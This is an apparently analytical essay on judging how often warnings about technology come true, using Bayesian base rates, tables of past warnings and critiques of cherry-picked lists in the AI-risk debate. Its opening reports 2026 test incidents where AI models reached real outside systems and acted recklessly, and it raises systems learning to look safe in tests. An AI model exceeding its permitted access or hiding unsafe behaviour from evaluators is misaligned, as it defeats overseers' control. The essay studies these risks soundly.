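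*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the third warning, an agency warning that AI systems with badly designed goals or training could do harm that nobody intended. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had got into real outside systems during security tests. In the cases Anthropic reviewed, the instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

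The 2016 warning came true, though on a small scale. But the testers had asked the models to break into systems, and human error let them out. The incidents support the claim that AI agents will sometimes go beyond what people intended, but they are much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take control.

A strict reader would count one of the three warnings as true, and a lenient reader would count all three. With the Jeffreys prior, those counts give estimates of 37.5% and 87.5%. Neither estimate is reliable, because each rests on only three famous cases picked by hand.

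How far a small harm should change someone's view of a large one depends on how likely the small harm would have been if the warning about the large one were false. Suppose somebody gives an AI takeover a 10% chance, and thinks that incidents like those of 2026 would be 90% likely by now if a takeover were coming and 60% likely if it were not. The incidents should raise their estimate to about 14%. If years of testing had produced no such incidents, the estimate should have dropped to about 3%. With these invented numbers, the incidents raise the estimate by less than their absence would have lowered it, because careless agents were likely whether or not a takeover was coming.

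The GPT-2 and deepfake warnings barely affect the estimate for a takeover, since a takeover would not depend on spam or fake recordings. They matter more for the British cyber warning. People did misuse both technologies, but the early effects were smaller than many had feared, as with Baldwin's bombers. That is a reason to expect less damage from AI-assisted attacks than the most alarming forecasts suggest.

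Small harms can also make large ones less likely, if people respond to them. The 1988 program revealed that the internet had no central point for handling security problems, and the US government soon funded an emergency response team. Australians had no such chance with the toads, because they did not measure the damage until it was too late to reverse. AI developers are getting early incidents to learn from, but those help only if more capable systems fail in equally visible ways. If systems learn to look safe in tests, developers could stop seeing incidents while the systems are still dangerous.

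## How the base rate moves: a worked example

The 88 alleged cases of needless regulation that Hansen and Tickner re-examined make a good first exercise, because the two researchers printed a verdict on every case and anyone can recount them. Most of the cases came from a few books about false alarms, including Mazur's. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had already sorted such cases into six categories. A recount of the full list gives these totals:

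| Verdict | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The claim of safety ignored another hazard | Nuclear power | 7 |
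| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | Regulators acted, and later science showed with high confidence that the risk was absent | Saccharin | 4 |

All 88 cases came from writers who presented them as false alarms, so by those writers' count 0% of the risks were real. Dividing the 28 real risks by all 88 cases gives 32%. Dividing them by only the 32 cases that were either real risks or false positives gives 88%.

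The 95% intervals for the last two figures, 23% to 42% and 73% to 96%, don't overlap, even though both figures come from the same list and the same verdicts. The intervals account for chance but not for the choice of which cases to count.

The 32% figure treats every undecided case as if it were false. The 88% figure avoids that mistake but leaves out warnings that led to no regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false warning by any ordinary standard, but it isn't counted because no health agency stopped the vaccinations. Whether regulators acted shouldn't matter to a base rate for warnings. Counting all 11 unregulated warnings as false lowers the rate from 88% to 65%. That is too low, because one of the 11 was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women.

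Two of the four false positives, swine flu and a corn disease, were not warnings about technology. By a rough count, four of the real risks were also mainly natural: radon gas, mould toxins in food, an amino acid in the blood and contaminated water in Sydney. Removing all six leaves 24 real risks out of 26 cases, or 92%, so this filter barely changes the base rate.

The source of the cases matters more. Of the 28 cases that Hansen and Tickner credit at least partly to a 1998 report by Lieberman and Kwon, 6 were real risks (21%). For Steven Milloy's 2001 book *Junk Science Judo*, it was 6 of 15 (40%). None of the six cases from a list of the "top ten unfounded health scares" of 2004 was a real risk or a false positive. Five were undecided, which is unsurprising for scares only a few years old.

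### Doubts about the verdicts

The categories set a higher standard for calling a warning false than for calling it true. A case counts as a real risk if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, but it counts as a false positive only if there is at least "high confidence" that there was no such risk, which Hansen and Tickner put at 67% or more. Real risks make up 88% of the cases classed as either real or false. That share would fall to 44% if all 32 undecided cases proved false, and rise to 94% if they all proved real.

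Acid rain shows how easily a case could count as real. Two of the books on Hansen and Tickner's list said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests, but found harm to some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude in the east. That harm was enough for the verdict "real risk". Someone who read the original warning as a forecast that forests in general would die could reasonably have called it false.

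In a broader criticism, *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria can make even a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

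Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach different totals. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and they remain confident that real false positives are rare.

How much Cox's criticism matters depends on how the disputed cases should be reclassified. Suppose half of the 28 cases labelled real risks were mislabelled. If those 14 belong with the undecided cases, the share of real risks among the remaining real risks and false alarms falls from 88% to 78%. If they were false alarms, it falls to 44%. Cox's examples mostly support the first correction, because failing to demonstrate harm doesn't prove there was none.

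Even if every verdict were correct, 88% would not be the base rate for warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner searched for alleged false alarms, so they had no reason to include a warning that everybody accepts as true, such as the one about thalidomide. They also probably missed false alarms that people quickly forgot. The list also provides little evidence about AI, since most of its cases are about food, medicines and pollution.

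### Twelve warnings and five features

The twelve warnings below, a smaller and more varied set, show the effect of filtering by the five features. They are hand-picked to teach the method. The share that came true is not an estimate of how often technology warnings come true, because a different choice of famous cases could have made it almost any number.

The coding follows five rules:

- A warning comes *from the field* if the warner worked on the technology or had training in the science of the harm.
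- A *new mechanism* is a way of causing harm that nobody had yet seen at work outside a laboratory.
- Harm is *permanent* if a society could not recover from it, so injuries to individuals don't count.
- *Agency* means here that the technology, or something it affects, makes copies of itself. *Misuse* means that somebody wants the harm.
- An *end point* is a date or event after which people could say that the warning had failed.

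| Warning | From the field | New mechanism | Permanent harm | Agency or misuse | End point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Yes | No | No | Neither | None | True |
| Bombing, 1932 | No | No | End of civilisation | Misuse | Next war | False |
| Cane toads, 1936 | Yes | No | Local | Agency | None | True |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Extinction | Neither | First bomb test | False |
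| Antibiotic resistance, 1945 | Yes | No | Unclear | Agency | None | True |
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | No | No | No | Neither | End of the 1970s | False |
| Ozone, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No | Neither | None | True |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Agency | None | False |
| Computer viruses, 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | Both | None | True |
| Grey goo, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Extinction | Agency | None | Open |
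| Year 2000 bug, 1993 | Yes | No | No | Neither | 1 January 2000 | Averted |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | No | Yes | Extinction | Neither | Start of the collider | False |

Several entries required a judgement about whether the warning came from inside the field. Paul Ehrlich was a biologist, but he had no particular training in famine or farming, so *The Population Bomb* counts as coming from outside. The leaded petrol warning is easier to place inside the field, because Yandell Henderson studied the effects of gases on the body. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that many experts gave similar warnings at a hearing in 1925.

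The verdict on leaded petrol also depends on which of Henderson's claims we score. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as calling leaded petrol "probably the greatest single question in the field of public health" that Americans had ever faced. The table scores only his claim that it would slowly poison people, which was true.

Grey goo stays open because nobody has built Drexler's machines, whereas researchers did go on to do the recombinant DNA experiments.

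### One filter at a time

Five of the ten resolved warnings were true. For each filter, the table below gives the Jeffreys estimate and a 95% interval. If k of n warnings were true, the interval is the middle 95% of the distribution Beta(k + 0.5, n − k + 0.5). The lower end is set to 0% if no warning was true, and the upper end is set to 100% if all were.

The textbook interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is too unreliable to use for sets this small. If three out of three warnings were true, it would run from 100% to 100%. The statisticians Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend three alternatives, including the Jeffreys interval. They find that, on average, the Jeffreys interval contains the true rate about as often as it should, even in quite small samples.

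| Filter | True, of those resolved | Jeffreys estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 50% | 22–78% |
| From the field | 5 of 7 | 69% | 35–94% |
| From outside the field | 0 of 3 | 13% | 0–54% |
| New mechanism | 2 of 5 | 42% | 9–79% |
| Familiar mechanism | 3 of 5 | 58% | 21–91% |
| End of civilisation or extinction | 0 of 3 | 13% | 0–54% |
| Any lesser harm | 5 of 7 | 69% | 35–94% |
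| Agency | 3 of 4 | 70% | 28–97% |
| No agency | 2 of 6 | 36% | 8–71% |
| Misuse | 1 of 2 | 50% | 6–94% |
| Has an end point | 0 of 4 | 10% | 0–44% |
| Has no end point | 5 of 6 | 79% | 44–98% |

The estimates run from 10% to 79%. Someone who wanted to dismiss Christiano's takeover warning could point out that it predicts the end of human control and quote 13%, while someone who wanted to support it could point out that he works in the field and quote 69%. Both descriptions of the warning are correct. But even the lowest and highest estimates in the table are barely distinguishable, because their wide intervals meet at about 44%.

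The intervals for subsets with no true warnings are probably still too narrow. Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys interval misses the true rate too often when that rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Their suggested correction raises the upper limit for 0 true warnings out of 3 from 54% to 71%. Filtering for extinction produces a subset with no true warnings, so anyone who reports one should use the corrected limit.

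The definition of a feature can matter as much as the choice of feature. "From the field" combines people who work on a technology with people who study the harm. Of the four resolved warnings from people who worked on the technology, two were true (antibiotic resistance and computer viruses) and two were false (atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA), which gives an estimate of 50%. The three warnings from people who only studied the harm, about leaded petrol, ozone and cane toads, were all true, which gives an estimate of 88%. Christiano works on the technology, so 50% is a better estimate for his warning than the 69% for both groups combined.

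The estimate is just as sensitive to how agency is defined. Suppose the definition covers not only things that copy themselves but also any harm that would continue after people stopped acting, as with an ignited atmosphere or a growing black hole. Atmospheric ignition and the collider then join the agency group, and its record drops from 3 of 4 to 3 of 6. The estimate falls from 70% to 50%, even though no verdict has changed.

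The definition makes less difference for permanent harm. Widening the filter to any permanent harm adds the cane toads and gives 1 of 4, or 30%. Also including the two unclear cases gives 2 of 6, or 36%.

### Several filters together

Each filter alone leaves out most of what makes Christiano's warning distinctive, so the next table combines them, adding one at a time.

| Filters | Warnings left | True, of those resolved | Jeffreys estimate | 95% interval |
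|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 22–78% |
| From the field | 9 | 5 of 7 | 69% | 35–94% |
| … and new mechanism | 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 12–88% |
| … and end of civilisation or extinction | 2 | 0 of 1 | 25% | 0–85% |
| … and agency | 1 | None resolved | 50% | 0–100% |

The estimate rises, falls twice and then doubles. It doubles because the agency filter removes atmospheric ignition, the only resolved case left, so the formula returns to its starting value of 50% without any new evidence. Only the grey goo warning passes all four filters, and it is still unresolved.

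That 50% matches Christiano's "coin flip" only by coincidence and is not historical support for his figure. The same prior would give 50% for any subset with no resolved cases, whatever its subject. The sceptical prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), would give 1% for the same empty subset.

The order of the filters changes the intermediate base rates but not the final one. Applying the agency filter first gives 70%, while applying the end-of-civilisation filter first gives 13%. Someone can therefore add filters until the number looks right, stop there, and describe the result as careful matching.

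The British cyber warning matches a different set of past warnings. It came from the field and involves a familiar mechanism, like the warnings about leaded petrol, cane toads and antibiotic resistance. Those three were all true, which gives an estimate of 88% and an interval from 46% to 100%. But the cyber warning also has a deadline, and the only warning from the field with both a familiar mechanism and a deadline is the year 2000 bug, which is an averted case. The bug is also a poor match on misuse, because nobody wanted it to do harm.

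### Averted, open and private cases

There is no neutral way to treat an averted case. Leaving out the year 2000 bug assumes that the case is uninformative, and counting the warning as false holds the programmers' repairs against them. Counting it as true assumes that disaster would have followed without those repairs. It is best to calculate the base rate each way and see how much it changes. The same check works for the other doubtful entries. Some people would call recombinant DNA an averted case, because researchers did take precautions. The fear of atmospheric ignition was private, so a strict definition of a warning would exclude it.

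| Change to the coding | All resolved | From the field | End of civilisation or extinction | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 69% | 13% | 70% |
| Year 2000 bug true | 54% | 72% | 13% | 70% |
| Year 2000 bug false | 46% | 61% | 13% | 70% |
| Recombinant DNA left out as averted | 55% | 79% | 13% | 88% |
| Recombinant DNA true | 59% | 81% | 13% | 90% |
| Grey goo false | 46% | 61% | 10% | 58% |
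| Atmospheric ignition left out | 55% | 79% | 17% | 70% |

No single change moves the overall estimate by more than 9 percentage points. The agency estimate is much less stable, ranging from 58% to 90% depending on how one treats two doubtful cases. The low estimate for the end of civilisation barely moves, but this is not very reassuring, because the subset is tiny and could hardly have contained a true warning of extinction.

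The year 2000 bug warning affects the estimate most in the small group of warnings with an end point. Counting it as true raises that group's estimate from 10% to 25%, while counting it as false lowers the estimate to 8%.

The estimate also depends on when the warnings are scored. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the means to measure small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Somebody scoring the five oldest warnings in 1960 would probably have relied on the 1926 committee and called leaded petrol a false alarm, and left the cane toads undecided. Only one of the four resolved warnings, antibiotic resistance, would have counted as true, giving an estimate of 30%. The same five warnings give 58% today, because the slow harms from leaded petrol and cane toads have since become clear.

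### Features that overlap

The filters seem to suggest that warnings about things that copy themselves do better than others, with 3 of 4 true compared with 2 of 6. Splitting both groups by whether the warning had an end point tells a different story:

| | No end point | Has an end point |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 of 4 true | No cases |
| No agency | 2 of 2 true | 0 of 4 true |

Among warnings without an end point, those about agency came true slightly less often than the others. The agency group had a higher rate overall only because all four warnings with an end point were false, and none of them were about agency. To show whether agency makes a difference, the table would need at least a few warnings that have an end point and are about things that copy themselves.

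The example also doesn't clearly show that warnings with end points are more likely to be false. If five of ten warnings are true and someone picks four at random, the chance that all four are false is 5 in 210, or about 2.4%. That figure makes the evidence against dated warnings look stronger than it is, because the cases were hand-picked and, with five features to try, one was fairly likely to show a striking gap by chance.

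Another, simpler explanation is that an undated warning can't miss a deadline, so the gap may be due more to how people score warnings than to how often warners are right.

Whether a warning had an end point is also correlated with who gave it. All three resolved warnings from outside the field had one, but of the seven from inside the field, only the warning about atmospheric ignition did, and it was false. So the good record of people in the field could be due to their knowledge or to the fact that they rarely gave an end point. Severity is also correlated with having an end point, because every resolved warning about extinction or the end of civilisation had one.

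Statisticians often use regression to separate overlapping features, but it can't make up for combinations that are missing from the data. If the severity question is whether the predicted harm would end civilisation, the ten resolved warnings cover only eight of the 32 possible combinations of answers to the five yes-or-no questions. The warnings about computer viruses and recombinant DNA have the same five answers, but one was true and the other false, so no rule based only on those answers could get both right.

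Christiano's warning has all five features: it comes from the field, describes a new mechanism, predicts the end of human control, involves agency and gives a deadline. None of the twelve past warnings has all five, but two have four. The atmospheric ignition warning, which was false, lacks agency, and the grey goo warning, which is still unresolved, lacks a deadline. Adding more warnings would help only if some of them had the missing combinations of features, especially dated warnings from people in the field about technologies that spread by themselves.

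## How optimists and pessimists have picked their cases

People who argue about AI in public cite a few past warnings, sometimes only one, and rarely explain how they chose them. Such comparisons mostly show what the speaker already believed. The habit is older than the debate about AI. The blog RealClimate observed that one side of the climate debate compares climate science to evolution or relativity, while the other compares it to eugenics.

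The debate over environmental hazards also produced two long lists of past warnings with opposite results. Their compilers explained how they chose their cases, so readers can trace each result to those choices.

### Twenty-six false alarms and fourteen true ones

Green and Armstrong's count of no accurate forecasts in 26 environmental alarms came from a method called *structured analogies*. It has four steps, which Gelman quotes in full:

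1. Search the literature for similar situations, and ask experts with different viewpoints to suggest more.
2. Drop the situations that fail the stated criteria or whose outcome is unknown.
3. Code the relevant features of the rest.
4. Forecast the new case from their outcomes, using a mechanical rule fixed in advance.

*Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) reports that, in earlier tests, the method predicted the outcomes of conflicts much more accurately than experts did with their unaided judgement. The conflicts included a group's occupation of a public building and an international crisis over water. But predicting how a conflict will end is a different task from judging whether a chemical is dangerous.

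For the climate study, Green and Armstrong asked experts about other cases of "widespread alarm" over serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. Experts asked about "alarm" may think first of false alarms. Of the 71 cases proposed, Green and Armstrong kept the 26 that met three criteria: the alarm rested on forecasts of a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed it; and it came with calls for strong action.

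The requirement that politicians endorsed the alarm probably matters most, because it excludes warnings they ignored. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured people who breathed it. A hundred years later, Britain decided to ban white asbestos. Green and Armstrong's entry for asbestos starts in 1939, 41 years after Deane's report.

The verdicts are a separate problem. *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), which was testimony to a committee of the US Congress, explained that Armstrong and Green had scored the cases themselves. An accurate forecast got +1, a forecast of harm that turned out minor or absent got 0, and a forecast in the wrong direction got −1. They called the findings preliminary and had published descriptions of only nine cases. The 2014 chapter gives a short reason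 for every verdict, and some are startling. It says there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did any harm in practice, and treats the warnings about CFCs, acid rain and second-hand smoke as false alarms too.

Gelman checked the two cases he knew something about, cancer from electrical wiring and lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had scored both as −1. Gelman thought wiring deserved a 0 because the consensus is that it has no effect on cancer. A −1 for radon would imply that breathing it at home saves lives, but he understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. One commenter on his post would have scored the radon warning as accurate, and another noted that none of the 26 cases had received a +1.

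Gelman also doubted that these cases were comparable to climate change. Radon and wiring could harm only a limited number of people, while the climate warnings include melting ice caps and the flooding of Bangladesh. He accepted that researchers can learn about large risks from small ones if they build the extrapolation into their model, which Green and Armstrong did not do.

In *Effects and outcomes of the global warming alarm*, an earlier version of the study, Green and Armstrong (2010) wrote that the findings seemed insensitive to which analogies they included. Every case in the set had the same verdict, so removing some couldn't change the rate, but changing a verdict or adding a case from outside the set could.

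The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) selects its cases in the opposite way. Its fourteen case studies, on subjects such as radiation, benzene and PCBs, all concern activities that governments regarded as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. It therefore includes only warnings that proved right, and officials were slow to respond to all of them.

The European Environment Agency was open about how it chose its cases. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Some people recommended an American booklet with about 25 examples, then declined an invitation to present the strongest half dozen. The agency also disclosed that its contributors had strong views and had often taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on ozone and had discovered the ozone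 hole. The selection suits a book about why governments act too late, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings prove correct. A second volume tried to fill the gap with Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms.

Four subjects appear both in the 2001 volume and on Green and Armstrong's list:

| Subject | Forecast that Green and Armstrong scored as wrong | Harm described in the agency's volume |
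|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Millions of extra deaths from tiny exposures | About 3,000 deaths a year in Britain, from past exposure |
| CFCs | Ozone loss and more skin cancer | Thousands of extra skin cancers over fifty years |
| Sulphur dioxide | Damage to forests and people | Dead fish and dying forests |
| Mad cow disease | 10 million human deaths by 2010 | A danger that official reassurances obscured |

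The entry for mad cow disease draws on the chapter's subtitle, "how reassurances undermined precaution", as listed in *The precautionary principle in the 20th century*, a later edition of the volume. Both sides could be right about asbestos and mad cow disease, because one side judged an extreme forecast that failed and the other judged a milder warning that came true. This explanation doesn't work for Green and Armstrong's verdict on CFCs, since scientists have measured the loss of ozone every year for decades.

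The combined lists cover 36 different subjects. The warnings were right on 14 of them (39%) if the four disputed warnings count as true, and on 10 (28%) if they count as false. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often warnings are right, because the pooled rate depends on how many cases each side happened to collect. If the agency had commissioned twenty more chapters on neglected hazards, the rate would have risen even though the history was the same.

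The European Environment Agency's second volume covers lead in petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and DDT, which are also on Green and Armstrong's list. Counting the warnings on all eight shared subjects as true would raise Green and Armstrong's base rate from 0% to 31%. This correction is generous, because the agency sometimes addressed different claims, but it shows how much the 0% figure depends on how each warning is judged.

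### Coffee, trains and electric light

Optimists about AI often use much shorter lists. Yann LeCun has compared the fear of AI with old fears about coffee, which some rulers disliked because they thought coffee houses bred revolution. The comparison implies choosing only familiar products that people now consider harmless. This leaves out products that people came to regard as dangerous, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, and including them gives the optimist a mixed record.

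The warnings about coffee were not clearly a false alarm, because rulers had reason to worry about what their subjects discussed in coffee houses. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, and two days later they stormed the Bastille.

The investor Sarah Guo made a broader comparison when she said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Her comparison includes any useful technology that somebody feared, however mildly. Victorian doctors warned that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and they were wrong. New Yorkers of the 1880s were right to fear overhead electric wires. But neither group predicted the end of the world. Counting only warnings that severe would exclude both cases, while counting milder ones leaves the optimist with one false warning and one true one.

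The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Many of the start-ups he invests in depend on AI (Fortune, 2023). He claims that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper stories, as evidence. A writer for Daily Maverick found the stories all "amusing in hindsight" and mostly the work of outraged journalists. But old warnings tend to seem amusing because they proved wrong, so a collection of amusing ones would leave out Yandell Henderson's warning about leaded petrol and Molina and Rowland's about ozone. When those are included, the pattern of groundless panic disappears. Even the car is an awkward example for Andreessen. Road crashes kill more than a million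 people a year, so anyone who warned in 1900 that cars would be deadly was right, although most people still think cars are worth having.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen concedes that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", but he objects that a panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate. This is a reasonable point about how people discuss risk, but it doesn't help predict the risk. If every important technology sets off a panic, whether or not it is harmful, then we can't use the panic about AI to judge whether AI is harmful.

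### A century of failed apocalypses

In an April 2026 essay for Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor chooses better cases, because he compares warnings about AI with other warnings that technology would end civilisation. This excludes fears about coffee and railway madness. He also leaves out fears that never caught on with the public, such as grey goo and particle accelerator accidents.

Landau-Taylor's series contains eight main fears before AI. People between the world wars expected modern weapons to destroy civilisation. After 1945 they feared the blast of nuclear bombs, then worldwide fallout, then a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests. The other four are overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. Landau-Taylor regards all eight as failed predictions because civilisation has survived. With the Jeffreys prior,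 0 out of 8 gives an estimated 5.6% chance that such a fear comes true, and the 95% interval reaches 26%.

But only three of the eight clearly failed: the interwar forecasts, overpopulation and the exhaustion of raw materials. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with today's arsenals, so the three nuclear forecasts remain untested. Landau-Taylor offers evidence against nuclear winter. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. This evidence weakens the forecast, but smoke from a hundred burning cities might behave differently.

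Pollution is at least partly an averted case. Landau-Taylor himself writes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s. The effects of global warming are still unfolding. Leaving out these five fears leaves three warnings, none of them true. The estimated chance that the next warning is true is then 12.5%, with an interval that reaches 54%, so the series no longer supports much confidence that the next one will be false.

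To his credit, Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately from the trend. He also accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, so we are surely closer to a real apocalypse than people were in 1918. This second point limits what his own series can prove, because failed predictions from when technology was weaker are a poor guide to what stronger technology will do.

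### The pessimists' examples

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries about AI, often argues against people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible by telling a story about two physicists. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

People who tell this story pick out a confident denial that soon proved wrong. They leave out denials that held up, such as scientists' claims that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine. They also skip the nine years between Szilard's idea and the first working chain reaction in 1942, which depended on other people's discovery of fission. With these included, the story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens. Optimists could cite Szilard too. In 1950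 he popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs" that would spread deadly fallout, and the public came to fear that they would kill all life on Earth, but nobody ever built one.

Other pessimists count only warnings with expert support. In a section of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo argues that most predictions of doomsday have been religious and that the few with broad scientific backing have a good record. Of the four he lists, he judges the Malthusian forecast of famine false and the warnings about the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war true, though the disasters were wholly or mostly averted. Counting three of the four as true gives an estimate of 70%.

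Landau-Taylor's list also includes climate change and nuclear war. He counts them as apocalypses that failed to arrive, while Petillo counts them as real threats that people held off. Both warnings remain unresolved. The ozone warning came true as a warning about ozone, but Petillo is counting threats to human existence, so it counts as averted. That leaves one resolved warning, which was false, and an estimate of 25%.

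Petillo says he worked from memory and tried not to cherry-pick, and he included Malthus partly to be fair to the other side. But he missed the false warning about recombinant DNA, which experts had backed. Adding it lowers the estimate to 58% on Petillo's verdicts and 17% on the stricter ones. The recombinant DNA warning did not strictly predict doomsday, but Petillo admits that the Malthusian one didn't either.

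Another approach is to reject the optimists' examples one by one. One essayist who fears AI considered trains, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider, the year 2000 bug and nuclear power, and found none of them even vaguely comparable. Either experts had been largely unconcerned about the end of the world, as with the collider, or hardly anyone had predicted it. It is sensible to compare AI only with warnings of extinction that many experts take seriously. But no case on the essayist's list meets that standard, so the list can't show that the AI warning is likely to be true.

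The list also left out the two cases that come closest to passing the filter, atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA, where the fears came from experts. If we relax the filter enough to include them, the record is 0 out of 2, which gives an estimate of 17%. The essayist did accept that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, critics may fairly say that people like the essayist cried wolf.

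*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), by the blogger algon33, accepts the optimists' examples but disputes their verdicts. It argues that television damaged people's ability to read complex works, coffee houses bred revolution, machines put textile workers out of work, and books weakened memory. This implies a filter for warnings about social change and a lenient reading of each one. Algon33 admits that people had predicted much worse and that the benefits outweighed the harm. On the lenient reading, all four warnings were true, which gives an estimate of 90%. If the warnings are read as predictions that society would collapse, none was true, and the estimate is 10%.

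The essay also gives little space to panics that came to nothing. It mentions the fear that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to the devil, and counts it as partly right because devils and orcs are now acceptable heroes. A reader objected that Satanism has remained a tiny religion, and that picking examples, whether right or wrong, is a very poor way to judge a new prediction. The reader argued that only unbiased data could refute sceptics' claim that people tend to overestimate new threats.

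In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the control of superintelligent AI with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, engineering fields in which a small mistake can ruin everything and is hard to correct in time. Their comparison emphasizes failures and leaves out many successes. The two Voyager probes worked for decades after launch, and most commercial reactors have never had a serious accident. If these successes are included, the parallels suggest that such engineering is difficult but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that engineers learned from earlier failures, and that nobody would survive to learn from a failure with superintelligent AI. The past cases illustrate this argument about AI but don't provide a base rate.

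### When a one-sided list is still evidence

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the coffee comparison on more general grounds. He argued that everyone already knew some past fears had been groundless, so hearing about one more should change nobody's mind. He then noticed that Russell's story, which he had once liked, has the same form. Its argument is that because one thing an expert called impossible turned out to be possible, superintelligence might be too.

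Alexander looked for a way to defend arguments that rest on a single past example. One example can refute somebody who claims to be certain, but few people on either side claim that. It can also remind listeners of many similar cases. An optimist who mentions coffee may want them to think of every groundless panic they know. But a pessimist can bring up tobacco and every other danger that people neglected, so the reminder is useful only if one kind of mistake is more common than the other. Alexander thought that hardly anyone had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

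His most useful suggestion is that an example's value depends on how the speaker found it. An example found by chance is weak evidence, and one that an advocate went looking for is worth almost nothing, because a determined search would have turned something up whether or not the advocate was right.

This is right for single examples, but a longer list can be informative even if an advocate chose it. Suppose we want to know whether 20% or 60% of past warnings came true, and an optimist presents ten false alarms. If the warnings are independent, the value of the list depends on how many the optimist had to choose from:

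| Where the ten false alarms came from | Chance of such a list if 20% come true | Chance if 60% come true | Strength of the evidence for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten warnings drawn at random | 11% | 0.01% | About 1,000 to 1 |
| The optimist's pick from 12 | 56% | 0.3% | About 200 to 1 |
| The optimist's pick from 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | None |

A list of ten false warnings chosen from a hundred is no evidence of how often warnings are false, because someone could find ten whether the rate was high or fairly low. If there were only twelve to choose from, nearly all of them must have been false. A biased list is therefore informative when it covers most of the cases that exist. Andreessen's newspaper clippings fall far short of that, because newspapers have printed a vast number of warnings. Landau-Taylor's series comes closer, because the public has widely feared the end of civilisation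 only a few times. The main doubt about his series is whether its verdicts on those fears are correct.

A failed search can also be informative if the people searching wanted it to succeed. Industry representatives had a strong incentive to give the European Environment Agency good examples of needless precaution, but they gave it none that it could use. This is some evidence that clear examples were scarce, although the agency's editors decided which examples were suitable. The essayist who rejected the past panics similarly asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and no reply met the essayist's standard. That result is weaker evidence because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the essayist's views.

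Cases that an advocate includes reluctantly deserve more weight than the rest, because the advocate was not looking for them. Two examples are Petillo's verdict on Malthus and Landau-Taylor's admission that some people between the world wars foresaw the bombing of cities.

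## Choosing and reporting a subset that others can check

An advocate and a careful researcher can arrive at the same base rate, and nobody who sees only the number can tell which of them produced it. Readers can tell if the researcher makes most of the choices before seeing results and publishes all of them. A workable order is:

1. Write down the features to match on, with a reason for each and a guess about whether it will raise or lower the rate.
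2. Ask someone who expects a different answer to write a separate list.
3. Put both lists in a dated public file.
4. Collect the warnings, and keep a record of every case left out.
5. Have two people code the features without knowing the verdicts, while other people decide the verdicts without seeing the codes.
6. Compute the rate for every defensible combination of choices and publish the whole range.
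7. Bring in direct evidence about AI last.

### Reasons before results

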